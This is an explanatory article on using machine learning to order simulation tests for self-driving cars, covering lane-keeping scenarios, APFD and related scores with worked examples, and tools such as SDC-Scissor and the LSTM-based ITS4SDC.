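# Prioritising test scenarios for autonomous vehicles and robots with machine learning

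## What is being ranked, and why does the order of tests matter?

Test prioritisation means ordering software tests so that failures should appear early. Developers of self-driving cars and robots particularly need it because they rely heavily on simulation, where a single drive can take minutes and there are always more situations worth trying. A machine-learning model trained on earlier test results can estimate which of the remaining tests are likely to fail, so developers can run those first.

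### A car, a road and a rule

Much of the research uses one simple task, in which a simulated car has to drive from one end of a road to the other without leaving its lane. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) sets the task on a sunny day, on a single flat road with plain green grass around it. The software that steers the car is the *system under test*, and the situation it has to handle, here the road and the weather, is the *scenario*.

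Such a road takes very little data to describe. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an ordered list of (x, y) points along the middle of the lane. The simulator, BeamNG.tech, joins the points into a smooth curve and draws the lanes on either side.

A scenario can't pass or fail without an *oracle*, the rule that decides the outcome. A fully specified scenario and its oracle together make a *test case*. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) gives much the same definition, taken from the vehicle safety specification ISO/PAS 21448. In *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2021) count a test as failed when the lane-keeping car goes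 more than two metres from the centre of its lane.

Whether a test drive counts as a failure depends on the lane-departure threshold that the testers choose. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) contains the records of 32,580 finished test drives, of which 12,654 failed. The researchers chose their threshold to get a fairly even mix of passes and failures. With a more forgiving threshold, some of the failed drives would have passed.

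Nor does a failure belong to the road alone. The driving software that comes with BeamNG.tech has a setting for how much risk it takes, and in the 2022 data of Birchler and colleagues 26% of the tests failed with a cautious setting and 96% with a reckless one. (The two sets of roads were not identical, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of this size.)

Papers in this field use different words for the same things. A failing test may be called "unsafe" or, from the tester's point of view, "effective". The word "fault" also has more than one meaning. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) summarises safety standards in which a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a system fail, and a failure is what happens when the fault shows itself. One steering fault could therefore make a car fail fifty tests, each on a different road. Birchler,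 Klikovits and colleagues (2025), who ran a contest between test-selection tools, count every failing test as a fault in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, so they would count fifty faults.

### From a sentence to a test that runs

Engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail, and the usual names for these levels come from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). A *functional* scenario describes the situation in words, for example a car following a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, on a bend. A *logical* scenario replaces the words with quantities, such as the lane width, the curve radius and the positions of the two vehicles, and gives each a range. A *concrete* scenario fixes one value for every quantity, which a simulator needs before it can run the scenario. Since the ranges are continuous, a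 single logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones.

Later work added an *abstract* level between the functional and logical levels, consisting of conditions that the traffic must satisfy. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, give the example of an overtaking car that must start 10 to 20 metres behind another car in the same lane and end up ahead of it.

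Prioritisation ranks concrete scenarios, which in the running example are individual lists of road points. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* that "concrete scenario" has two meanings. It can be a specification of the starting conditions, written before a run, or a full record of where everything was at each moment, available only afterwards. A model meant to save simulation time has to predict before the run, so it has only the specification. It can use the shape of the third bend, for example, but not the speed at which the car took it.

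### How many tests fit into a night

Exhaustive testing on real roads is expensive and dangerous, and Zhang and colleagues call the number of possible driving scenarios virtually infinite. Simulation removes the danger but is slow, because the program has to compute the physics of the car and its surroundings, often on graphics processors. BeamNG.tech also models how the car's body bends. Birchler and colleagues say a single driving test takes several minutes, while an ordinary software test takes seconds or milliseconds.

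Some simulations are much slower. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-Box and Black-Box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (Arrieta, 2025) collects figures from earlier studies: one simulated minute took ten minutes to compute for two driver-assistance systems, a set of 20 realistic tests took 8.2 hours, and single simulations ran for up to an hour.

Lane-keeping tests are at the cheap end. In the 2025 contest, a tool that picked tests at random spent 156 seconds of simulation for each failing test it found, and 38% of its picks failed. Multiplying the two gives about 59 seconds per test. (This is rough, since both figures are averages over 36 test suites.)

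Suppose, then, that a developer has 10,000 tests of one minute each, and ten machines that are free for an eight-hour night. The whole suite needs 167 machine-hours and the night offers 80. By morning 4,800 tests have finished and 5,200 have not. Slower tests make the picture a good deal worse:

| Time per test | Basis for the figure | Tests finished in one night | Nights needed for 10,000 tests |
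|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Lane keeping, from the 2025 contest of Birchler and colleagues | 4,800 | 2.1 |
| 5 minutes | An assumed value for the "several minutes" of Birchler and colleagues in 2022 | 960 | 10.4 |
| 24.6 minutes | 20 tests in 8.2 hours, from Arrieta | 195 | 51 |
| 60 minutes | The longest single simulations, from Arrieta | 80 | 125 |

How much the order matters depends on the *failure share*, the fraction p of the tests that fail. If 500 of the 10,000 one-minute tests would fail, p is 0.05. In random order, the 4,800 tests run on the first night would include about 240 of those failures. In a perfect order, all 500 would run in the first 50 minutes. No real method produces a perfect order, but an imperfect one can still find failures much sooner than a random one. When failures are common, there is less to gain at the start of a run. In SensoDat, for example, p is 0.39,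 so even in random order a failure turns up about every two and a half tests.

### Rerunning tests after every change

Driving software changes constantly, and a change that improves the car's line through one bend can spoil it in another. Developers therefore rerun existing tests after a change to check that what worked before still works, which is called *regression testing*. If the suite of one-minute tests had to run only once, the developer could wait a little over two nights and ignore the order. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2012), a survey of methods for ordinary software, calls the simplest policy, rerunning every test, "retest-all". It notes that test suites tend to grow with the software, until retest-all may take too many resources.

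Testing cars and other machines involves extra reruns. Arrieta describes how engineers first test a model of the controller, then its code, sometimes the same code on the processor it will finally use, and then the control unit connected to a simulated vehicle. They run the tests several times at each stage.

Yoo and Harman distinguish three ways to handle a test suite that is too large to run in full. *Minimisation* removes redundant tests from the suite. *Selection* picks the tests relevant to the present change and skips the others. *Prioritisation* keeps every test and changes only the order, assuming that testing may stop at any point. All three work with existing tests, whereas *test generation* creates new scenarios. The roads in SensoDat, for instance, came from generators such as Frenetic and AmbieGen, which use genetic algorithms to evolve roads that push the car towards or over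 the edge of its lane.

A *failure predictor*, a model that estimates before a run how likely a test is to fail, can serve both prioritisation and selection. Sorting all the roads by their predicted scores is prioritisation, and running only those above 0.5, or only the first 4,800, is selection. Yoo and Harman note that tests can be selected by ordering the whole suite and taking the first n, but that a better choice may exist for any particular n, because an order has to be good for every stopping point.

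The two uses differ in what a wrong score costs. A failing road with a low score comes late in a prioritised run, but it does come if the run finishes. Under selection nobody ever drives it. (And if the machines stop at dawn with 5,200 tests to go, the developer has made a selection, intended or not.)

The term "selection" has also changed meaning in driving research. Yoo and Harman use it only for picking tests that are relevant to the changed parts of a program, typically by analysing the code. In the 2025 contest, the aim was to pick roads that would make the car fail, and the tools could learn from the results of earlier drives.

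### Ways to order a suite

Nobody knows which tests will fail until they have run, so every method orders them using information that is available beforehand and is expected to correlate with failure.

The first such stand-ins came from ordinary software testing. Greca and co-authors (2023) note that research on making regression testing more efficient dates from the 1980s. According to Yoo and Harman, Wong and colleagues were the first to mention prioritisation, for tests that a selection method had already picked, and Harrold and Rothermel then developed it in a more general form. Rothermel and colleagues tried several stand-ins on a benchmark set of programs. Some orders began with the tests that executed the most statements or branches of the program, and others with the tests that were best at detecting small errors planted in the code. All revealed faults sooner than a random order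 or no ordering at all. The best averaged 74.5% on APFD, a score for how early the faults appear, while an order made with full knowledge of the faults reached 88.5%.

*Coverage-based ordering* grew out of this work. It arranges tests to cover every item of interest as early as possible. In ordinary software these items are parts of the program, but for a car they can be kinds of situation, such as sharp left bends or long straights.

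*Random ordering* just shuffles the tests. It costs nothing, and it is the usual baseline for judging anything cleverer.

*Diversity-based ordering* is based on the hypothesis that dissimilar tests are more likely to find faults. In the procedure Arrieta describes, each step adds the test that differs most from those already in the order. For roads, this can mean comparing measurements such as length and number of turns.

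*Search-based ordering* tries to improve the whole order of tests. A genetic algorithm starts with many random orders, scores each with a formula, combines the better ones, makes small random changes and repeats for many rounds. SDC-Prioritizer, a 2021 tool by Birchler and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm with formulas that favour orders in which varied and quick tests come early. It needs no record of which roads failed in the past.

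*Learned ordering* does need such a record. Take the roads that the car has already driven. For each one, write down a few numbers that follow from its shape, such as its length, its number of left turns and the radius of its tightest turn, and next to them whether the test passed or failed. Training a *classifier* on this table means letting an algorithm adjust a formula until it tends to give high values to the roads that failed and low values to the roads that passed. One of the simplest such formulas is logistic regression, which SDC-Scissor, the 2022 tool of Birchler and colleagues, can use:

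score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here x₁ to xₖ are the numbers that describe the road, and b₀ to bₖ are weights learned in training. The score lies between 0 and 1. The developer computes the score for roads the car has never driven and sorts them from highest to lowest. If three roads score 0.91, 0.40 and 0.07, the developer tests the car on them in that order.

Prioritisation works even when the scores are inaccurate as probabilities, as long as they put the tests in the right order. If the true chances of failure were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, the order would still be right. Accuracy matters more for a selection rule with a cut-off at 0.5, which would run the first road with its score of 0.91 but skip it with the true figure of 0.45.

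Scoring takes far less time than driving. In the 2025 contest, the slowest tool averaged about a minute to prepare and 16 seconds to choose its tests from a suite. Suites averaged about 180 roads, which would take about three hours to simulate at a minute each.

Prioritisation reached simulated driving around 2020, after some years of use on other machines. Birchler and colleagues list earlier work on satellites, electric windows, industrial tanks and cruise controllers, but they could not simply reuse those methods. Some compared tests by signals that exist only after the simulation has run. Code coverage is also hard to measure, because such systems typically contain many components from outside suppliers, whose source code the tester may not have. Birchler and colleagues therefore ranked tests by the shape of the road, which is known before the simulation runs. The organising conference,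 ICST, has since changed the contest's task from selection in 2025 to prioritisation in 2026.

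## How is a test order scored?

Testers usually compare different orders of the same suite by APFD, the *average percentage of faults detected*, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when failures come earlier. Nobody can compute it in advance. Yoo and Harman point out that finding the order with the best possible APFD requires knowing every fault the suite can reveal, which a developer would know only after running all the tests. Researchers therefore use APFD in experiments, where they take a suite of finished test drives, hide the results from the ranking method, and then check where it placed the failing tests.

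### APFD on ten tests

Suppose a suite has n tests, of which m fail, and TF_i is the position of the i-th failing test in the order. Then

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TF_m) / (n·m) + 1/(2n)

The large fraction is the average position of the failing tests, divided by n. APFD is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures found against the share of tests run. Each failing test raises the curve by 1/m over a width of 1/n. Because the curve slopes across that width, half of the width counts towards the area, which gives the small final term, 1/(2n).

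If a car leaves its lane on three of ten test roads, an order could run those three early, at positions 1, 2 and 5. The positions add up to 8, so the APFD is 1 − 8/30 + 1/20 = 0.783. An order that runs them later, at positions 4, 7 and 9, has a sum of 20 and an APFD of 1 − 20/30 + 1/20 = 0.383. Random orders average exactly 0.5, however many tests fail.

In the original definition, TF_i is the position of the first test that reveals fault i, so several failing tests with the same cause count once. This requires knowing which fault caused each failure, and driving data usually doesn't record that. *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (2021), a review of the field, accepts counting failing tests instead when the faults are unknown. *TERMINATOR* (2019), which ranks user interface tests, calls this a compromise.

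Ties are a smaller problem. If a failure predictor gives forty roads the same score, their order depends on something irrelevant, such as their position in the file, and APFD changes with that order. Yoo and Harman describe work by Korel and colleagues, who argued for averaging over all the orders a method could have produced.

### A perfect order scores less than 1

The best order of the ten roads puts the failures at 1, 2 and 3, and it scores only 0.85. Three failing tests can't all be first. In general the best positions are 1 to m, which add up to m(m+1)/2, so

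best APFD = 1 − (m+1)/(2n) + 1/(2n) = 1 − m/(2n) = 1 − p/2

where p is the failure share, m/n. With p = 0.3 this gives 0.85, as it should. The worst order scores p/2, here 0.15.

The highest possible APFD changes with the driving software, even if the roads stay the same. In their 2021 study, Birchler and colleagues ran one set of about 5,600 roads with two driving systems. The first failed on 45% of the roads and the second on 19%, so a perfect order would score 0.77 for the first system and 0.91 for the second. An APFD of 0.75 would therefore be close to perfect for the first system but well short of it for the second.

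*Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) states in its definition that a higher APFD means a better order when the number of faults and the number of items to rank are fixed. Papers on driving tests don't always give the highest possible APFD next to the score, but it can be calculated from the share of tests that fail. For SensoDat, where 39% of tests fail, the maximum is about 0.81, so the 0.80 that the best tool averaged in a 2026 contest on that data is much closer to perfect than it looks.

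APFD is undefined for a suite with no failures, because the formula would divide by zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (2020) reports that some earlier work gave such suites a score of 1 and included them in the average, with misleading results. If half the suites had no failures, a random order would average 0.75 under that convention.

### APFD and AUC measure the same thing

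People who build classifiers usually judge them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing test ranks above a randomly chosen passing one. AUC is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0.5 over random orders. If each failing test counts as a separate fault, APFD is AUC on a different scale.

To see why, count the pairs in the wrong order, meaning a passing test ahead of a failing one. The i-th failing test has TF_i − 1 tests ahead of it, and i − 1 of those are failing tests, which leaves TF_i − i passing ones. Over all the failing tests, the number of wrong pairs is the sum of the positions minus m(m+1)/2. There are m(n−m) pairs altogether, so

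AUC = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_m − m(m+1)/2) / (m(n−m))

Solving this for the sum of the positions and putting the result into the formula for APFD gives

APFD = ½ + (1 − p)(AUC − ½)

The ten roads have 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, and 1 − p is 0.7:

| Order | Positions of the failures | Wrong pairs | AUC | ½ + 0.7 × (AUC − ½) | APFD from the positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
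| Early | 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 0.905 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Late | 4, 7, 9 | 14 | 0.333 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Worst | 8, 9, 10 | 21 | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

On any one suite, then, APFD and AUC always agree about which of two orders is better, and a paper that reports both has one piece of evidence rather than two. Between suites, AUC is the safer number because its ceiling is always 1. To convert, use AUC = (APFD − p/2)/(1 − p). For the two driving systems above, an APFD of 0.75 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.95 where 45% of the tests fail, and about 0.81 where 19% do. (The conversion is exact for a single suite. For an average over suites with different failure shares it is only approximate.)

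The equation also does not hold when several failing tests count as one fault, because APFD depends only on the first failure from each fault, while AUC depends on every failure.

### Counting minutes instead of tests

APFD treats a ten-second drive and a ten-minute drive as the same expense. It also treats all faults as equally serious. Elbaum, Malishevsky and Rothermel (2001) addressed both problems in *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, with the measure now known as APFDC. As Yoo and Harman give it, t_j is the cost of the test at position j, f_i is the severity of fault i, and

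APFDC = Σ f_i × (t_{TF_i} + … + t_n − ½ t_{TF_i}) / ((t₁ + … + t_n) × (f₁ + … + f_m))

The sum runs over the m faults. Each fault contributes the testing time left when the test that reveals it begins, minus half of that test's own time. The score is the same area as before, but with time on the horizontal axis instead of the number of tests.

In the early order, the failures are at positions 1, 2 and 5. If one failing road takes five minutes to simulate and the other nine roads take one minute each, the suite takes 14 minutes. With the slow road first, APFDC is 0.61. Swapping it with the failing road in fifth place raises APFDC to 0.80, because two failures now turn up in the first two minutes. APFD is 0.783 in both cases.

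In driving research, the score usually ignores differences in fault severity. Birchler and colleagues set all severities equal in 2021 because they knew of no technique for measuring the severity of a self-driving car's faults. A car that drifts just over the limit on an empty road therefore counts as much as one that leaves the road. Simulation times are easier to estimate. When the same researchers ran 50 randomly chosen tests ten times each, the simulation time of a test varied by only about 1%.

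*ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) also reports two simpler measures. *Time to first fault* is the simulation time up to and including the first failing test, and *time to last fault* is the same for the last failing test. If each of the ten roads takes a minute, these times are 1 and 5 minutes for the early order, and 4 and 9 minutes for the late order. *Incorporating fault-proneness estimations into coverage-based test case prioritization methods* (2019) mentions a version of the first measure that counts tests instead of time, the percentage of tests run up to the first failure.

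Time to first fault and time to last fault each depend on a single test. One lucky guess makes time to first fault look excellent, and one odd road that the model badly misjudges can push time to last fault to the end of the run, even if every other failure came early. But both are in seconds, so a developer can compare them directly with the length of a night.

### The 2026 contests print a different APFDC

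Two 2026 contests for tools that rank driving tests used APFDC. The ICST report and its sister report, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026), print the same formula:

APFDC = 1 − (CF₁ + … + CF_m) / (C_total · m) + 1/(2m)

CF_i is the total simulation time up to and including the i-th failing test, and C_total is the time for the whole suite. This is not the formula of 2001. With equal severities, the original can be rearranged into the same shape, and everything matches except the last term:

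original APFDC = 1 − (CF₁ + … + CF_m) / (C_total · m) + (average time of a failing test) / (2 · C_total)

If all tests take equally long, the last term of the original becomes 1/(2n) and the formula turns back into APFD, as it should. The printed formula gives a score that is too high by 1/(2m) − 1/(2n), because it adds half the height of a step in the curve instead of half the width. For the ten roads at a minute each, this adds 0.117, which raises the early order's score from 0.783 to 0.900 and the late order's from 0.383 to 0.500.

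The error grows as failures become rarer. For 100 tests of equal length:

| Failing tests | Perfect order, original | Perfect order, as printed | Random order, original | Random order, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 1.070 | 0.500 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 1.490 | 0.500 | 0.995 |

If only one test fails, a random order would score almost 1 on average, and a perfect order would score well above 1, the supposed maximum. In a suite of 10,000 equally long tests, a perfect order would score above 1 whenever fewer than 100 tests fail.

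The published results suggest that the contest software uses the formula as printed, so the error is probably more than a misprint. Under the original formula, the scores of an order and its exact reverse always add up to 1, so random orders average 0.5 however long the tests take. Aryan and colleagues report that the random baseline averaged 0.50 on APFD and 0.52 on APFDC, on suites of 10 to 200 tests drawn at random from SensoDat. For suites of those sizes, with 39% of tests failing and equal test times, the printed formula gives an average of 0.516, which rounds to the reported 0.52.

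The original formula was available before the 2026 contests. *How Do Static and Dynamic Test Case Prioritization Techniques Perform* (2018) gives the same formula as Yoo and Harman. Birchler and colleagues used it in 2021 with equal fault severities. Two of them, Christian Birchler and Sebastiano Panichella, are also organisers of the 2026 contests.

The surplus has little effect on the contests themselves. It depends on which tests fail and how long they take, not on their order, so two tools that rank the same suite get the same surplus. With 39% of tests failing, it is also small except in the shortest suites. It could distort a comparison between tools whose averages cover different suites, and two of the tools in the ICST report produced valid orders for only about 14% of their suites. It would be a serious problem if somebody reused the formula on a suite with few failures, or compared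 its scores with APFDC scores from other papers.

### When failures are rare

How long does a random order take to reach its first failure? The m failing tests split the n − m passing ones into m + 1 stretches: one before the first failure, one after the last, and the rest in between. In a random order all the stretches have the same expected length, (n − m)/(m + 1). The first failure comes directly after the first stretch, so its expected position is

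(n − m)/(m + 1) + 1 = (n + 1)/(m + 1)

In a random order, the first failure comes on average at position 2.6 for SensoDat, but at position 909 for a suite of 10,000 tests with only ten failures. At a minute per test, one machine would need about 15 hours to reach it. Mature driving software is presumably closer to the second case, since developers fix the failures they find.

A good AUC is less informative in that case. Suppose a failure predictor flags 90% of the failing tests and 5% of the passing ones. If 3,900 of 10,000 tests fail, it flags 3,510 failing tests and 305 passing ones, so 92% of the tests it flags are real failures. If only ten of the 10,000 fail, it flags nine of them along with about 500 passing tests, so fewer than 2% are real failures. The predictor distinguishes failing from passing tests equally well in both suites, but in the second, passing tests outnumber failing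 ones by far more.

Two test orders can have the same AUC and APFD even if one reveals its first failure much later. For example, suppose two predictors each rank 10,000 one-minute tests, ten of which fail. Predictor A puts 500 passing tests first and then all ten failures, at positions 501 to 510. Predictor B puts nine failures in the first nine places and the tenth at position 5,010. The failures' positions add up to 5,055 in both cases, so both predictors have an AUC of 0.950 and an APFD of 0.9495. A developer running the tests on one machine would see the first failure after one minute with B, but only after more than eight hours with A.

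Chance also affects the score more when there are few failures. According to the review of machine-learning methods, all versions of APFD assume that faults are frequent enough for an accurate assessment. If 3,900 of 10,000 tests fail, the APFD of a random order has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so a score of 0.55 is clear evidence that a method does better than chance. If ten fail, the standard deviation is about 0.09, and roughly one random order in six will score above 0.59. A single suite with a handful of failures therefore can't show that one method beats another by a few hundredths.

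One remedy is to set a budget of tests and count the failures they find. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), a study of ranking inputs for neural networks, reports such a measure, called *test-relative coverage*, alongside APFD. It divides the number of failures found within the budget by the most that could have been found, which is the smaller of the budget and the total number of failures. A perfect order therefore scores 1 whatever share of the tests fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration* (2018) instead adapts APFD to runs that stop early. Its *normalised APFD* replaces the 1 at the start of the APFD formula with the share of failures found before the stop, so failures that the run never reaches lower the score. If the run finds every failure, the result is ordinary APFD.

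Budget measures do distinguish between the two predictors, but which one scores higher depends on the budget. Within 100 tests, predictor A finds none of the ten failures and scores 0, while B finds nine and scores 0.9. Within the 4,800 tests that ten machines can run in a night, A finds all ten, while B still finds only nine.

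## How does a model predict that a car will leave its lane before the test is run?

A program turns lists of road points into a test order in four steps. It joins each road's points into a smooth centre line and calculates *features* from it, numbers that describe the road's shape. A trained model computes a score from the features, and the program sorts the roads by score. Existing tools differ mainly in their features and the type of model they use.

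The shape of a road can predict failure because a car can only take a bend so fast. On flat ground the highest safe speed is

v = √(μ × r × g)

where r is the radius of the bend, μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Driver.AI, one of two driving programs that Birchler and colleagues used in their 2022 study, plans its speed with this formula. The bends in their data have radii between 2 and 47 metres. With a friction coefficient of 0.8 (an assumed value), the speed limits for those radii would be about 14 and 69 km/h.

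A car leaves its lane when it reaches a bend too fast. A good prediction has to account for how tight the bend is and how fast the car will be going when it gets there. The road points show how tight the bend is, but the speed depends on the road before the bend and on the driving software.

### SDC-Scissor: sixteen numbers for each road

Later tools are usually compared with SDC-Scissor, the tool from the 2022 study. SDC-Scissor divides each road into straights, left turns and right turns, and summarises the road in 16 features. Six describe the road as a whole: its length, the straight-line distance from start to finish, the numbers of left turns, right turns and straights, and the sum of all the turn angles. The other ten are the mean, median, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the turn angles and of the turn radii.

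Birchler and colleagues first compared logistic regression with three other classifiers on these features. Naive Bayes estimates whether a road's feature values are more typical of failing or passing roads, treating the features as independent. J48 builds a decision tree, which classifies a road through a series of questions, such as whether its tightest radius is below some value. A random forest combines many such trees.

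The researchers trained on 80% of the roads and tested on the other 20%, separately for each driving program and setting. In the training part they duplicated roads with the rarer outcome until passes and failures were equally common. They left the test part as it was. Logistic regression gave these results:

| Driving software | Roads driven | Failed | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
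| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 1,178 | 26% | 43% | 87% | 0.73 |
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | 5,638 | 45% | 78% | 65% | 0.72 |
| BeamNG.AI, reckless | 1,729 | 96% | 99.6% | 83% | 0.88 |
| Driver.AI | 5,630 | 19% | 23% | 57% | 0.56 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged roads that really fail, and *recall* is the share of failing roads that the model flags. Birchler and colleagues did not publish the AUC values, which follow from their figures. For a model that only answers yes or no, AUC is the average of the shares of failing and passing roads that it gets right, if a tie counts as half. (The 0.88 is unreliable, because the test part for the reckless setting contained only about 15 passing roads.)

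The published figures for the moderate setting probably have their labels swapped. They imply that 55% of the test roads failed, but only 45% of the roads in the whole dataset did. Swapping the labels gives a precision of 65% and a recall of 78%, close to the 65% and 80% in the paper's abstract. The AUC is 0.72 either way. The other three classifiers score between 0.65 and 0.69 on the same roads, so the choice of classifier makes only a small difference.

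The predictions for Driver.AI are hardly better than chance, as 23% of the flagged roads fail, compared with 19% of all roads. Birchler and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance between passes and failures, but the cautious BeamNG.AI data is nearly as unbalanced and gives a much better result. A more likely reason is that Driver.AI already sets its speed by the radius of each turn, so a tight bend predicts failure less well.

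### How much testing SDC-Scissor saves

SDC-Scissor selects tests but does not order them. In the experiments, it drew at random from the roads it predicted would fail, so a road with a score of 0.51 was as likely to run first as one with a score of 0.99.

Birchler and colleagues compared SDC-Scissor with random selection on BeamNG.AI's moderate setting by counting the tests each needed to find ten failures, averaged over 30 repetitions. When 5% of the roads caused failures, random selection needed 171 tests and 141 minutes of simulation, while SDC-Scissor needed 98.5 tests and 84 minutes. When 70% caused failures, random selection needed 14 tests and SDC-Scissor needed 11.

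In another experiment, a generator produced new roads for six hours, and the machine tested them as they were generated. Without a filter, it tested 472 roads, of which 195 failed. With SDC-Scissor as a filter, it tested 405, of which 265 failed. The researchers later tested the 309 roads that the filter had rejected, and about 58 of them failed too. A version of the filter that started with only 60 training roads, and retrained as results came in, found 256 failures in six hours.

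SDC-Scissor also beat the much simpler rule of picking the longest roads. The failure rate was 80% for roads picked by logistic regression, 60% for the longest roads and 43% for random ones. However, the percentages for all the classifiers and for the length rule are multiples of ten, which suggests that each method picked only ten roads. If so, logistic regression found eight failures and the length rule found six, which is weak evidence that logistic regression is better.

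Training the model takes less than a second, but obtaining the labels is slow. For a newer collection of 3,559 roads, the simulations alone took more than 12 hours.

### The order of the bends

The 16 features don't capture the order of a road's straights and bends. Suppose one road has 200 metres of straight, then a tight left bend, then 20 metres of straight. A second road has the same bend, but with the 20 metres before it and the 200 metres after. All 16 features are identical for the two roads, yet the car reaches the bend at a much higher speed on the first.

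*An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (Güllü, Shah and Pfahl, 2025) describes several cases, among 10,000 roads driven in simulation, where the danger of a bend depends on the road before it. A sharp bend near the start is often harmless because the car has not yet picked up speed, but a gentle bend after a long straight can send it off the road. When one bend follows another, the first may slow the car enough to get it through the second.

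ITS4SDC therefore represents each road as a sequence. Each road has 197 points, which form 196 segments. For each segment, the tool records the length and the change of direction from the previous segment.

The model is an LSTM (*long short-term memory*), a type of neural network for sequences. It processes the segments one at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each segment to the next. Training determines what a new segment adds to these numbers and what it erases. In principle, the numbers can reflect the car's probable speed.

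ITS4SDC uses 220 LSTM cells and processes each road in both directions, because the driving software also slows down for bends ahead. With 8,000 or more training roads, processing them only forwards worked just as well. A final layer turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the car passes the test.

Its successor, ITEP4SDC, ranks tests instead of selecting them. It was the only tool that Aryan and colleagues received for the 2026 SBFT contest. *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026) describes a single-layer LSTM, again with 220 cells, that uses a third feature for each segment, its curvature. A low score still means a likely failure, so ITEP4SDC sorts the roads from the lowest score to the highest.

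### Working out the curvature of three points

Curvature is one divided by the radius of a bend, so a tighter bend has a higher curvature. ITEP4SDC uses the *Menger curvature*, which comes from the circle that passes through three neighbouring points. If d₁₂, d₂₃ and d₁₃ are the distances between the points and A is the area of the triangle they form, the curvature is

κ = 4A / (d₁₂ × d₂₃ × d₁₃)

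Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (18, 6), in metres. The distances are:

- d₁₂ = 10
- d₂₃ = √(8² + 6²) = 10
- d₁₃ = √(18² + 6²) = 18.97

Half the perimeter is s = 19.49, and Heron's formula gives the area:

A = √(s(s − d₁₂)(s − d₂₃)(s − d₁₃)) = 30

The curvature is therefore

κ = (4 × 30) / (10 × 10 × 18.97) = 0.063 per metre

which corresponds to a radius of 15.8 metres. With the friction coefficient of 0.8 from before, the car could take this bend at about 40 km/h.

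For the segment between the second and third points, the three features are a length of 10 metres, a change of direction of 36.9 degrees and a curvature of 0.063. The curvature can be calculated from the two segment lengths and the angle between them, but including it may help because the network then doesn't have to learn the calculation from examples.

### An accuracy of 0.87 on one set of roads and 0.63 on another

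Güllü and colleagues compared ITS4SDC with SDC-Scissor on two collections of roads, their own 10,000 and the newer 3,559 from Birchler and colleagues. Both collections used the same road generator and driving settings. When the training and test roads came from the same collection, the researchers used *cross-validation*, in which they split the roads into ten equal parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other nine.

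| Model | Training roads | Test roads | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | From the 10,000 | From the 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| SDC-Scissor, logistic regression | From the 10,000 | From the 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| ITS4SDC | From the 3,559 | From the 3,559 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| SDC-Scissor, logistic regression | From the 3,559 | From the 3,559 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
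| ITS4SDC | All 10,000 | All 3,559 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ITS4SDC | All 3,559 | All 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Only the first row shows a result clearly better than predicting that every road will pass. There, ITS4SDC recognised about 80% of the failing roads. Güllü and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did better there because it had more training data. But the model trained on all 10,000 roads still reached only 0.63 on the other collection, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that the road generator, a genetic algorithm, produced many near-copies, and some ended up in both the training and test sets.

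Accuracy understates the ability of the model trained on the 10,000 roads. It flagged about 55% of the failing roads in the other collection and 33% of the passing ones, so ordering tests by its scores should still be better than ordering them at random.

A more general claim also seems to be based on the same 3,559 roads. Birchler and colleagues tried more than 700 combinations of model settings and added two features, but could not get the average F-score, which combines precision and recall, above 60%. They concluded that there is a limit to what features available before a run can predict. One of their models predicted a pass for every road, and its score matches the share of passing roads in this collection. The limit may therefore be due more to these particular roads than to road features in general.

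### Transformers, filters and pictures

Several later tools use *transformers*, the type of neural network behind large language models. A transformer compares every road segment with every other, instead of passing information along the road one segment at a time. It can therefore directly connect a bend with a long straight many segments earlier. *RoadGeom Transformer SDCTest at the SBFT 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes an early example, a test selector.

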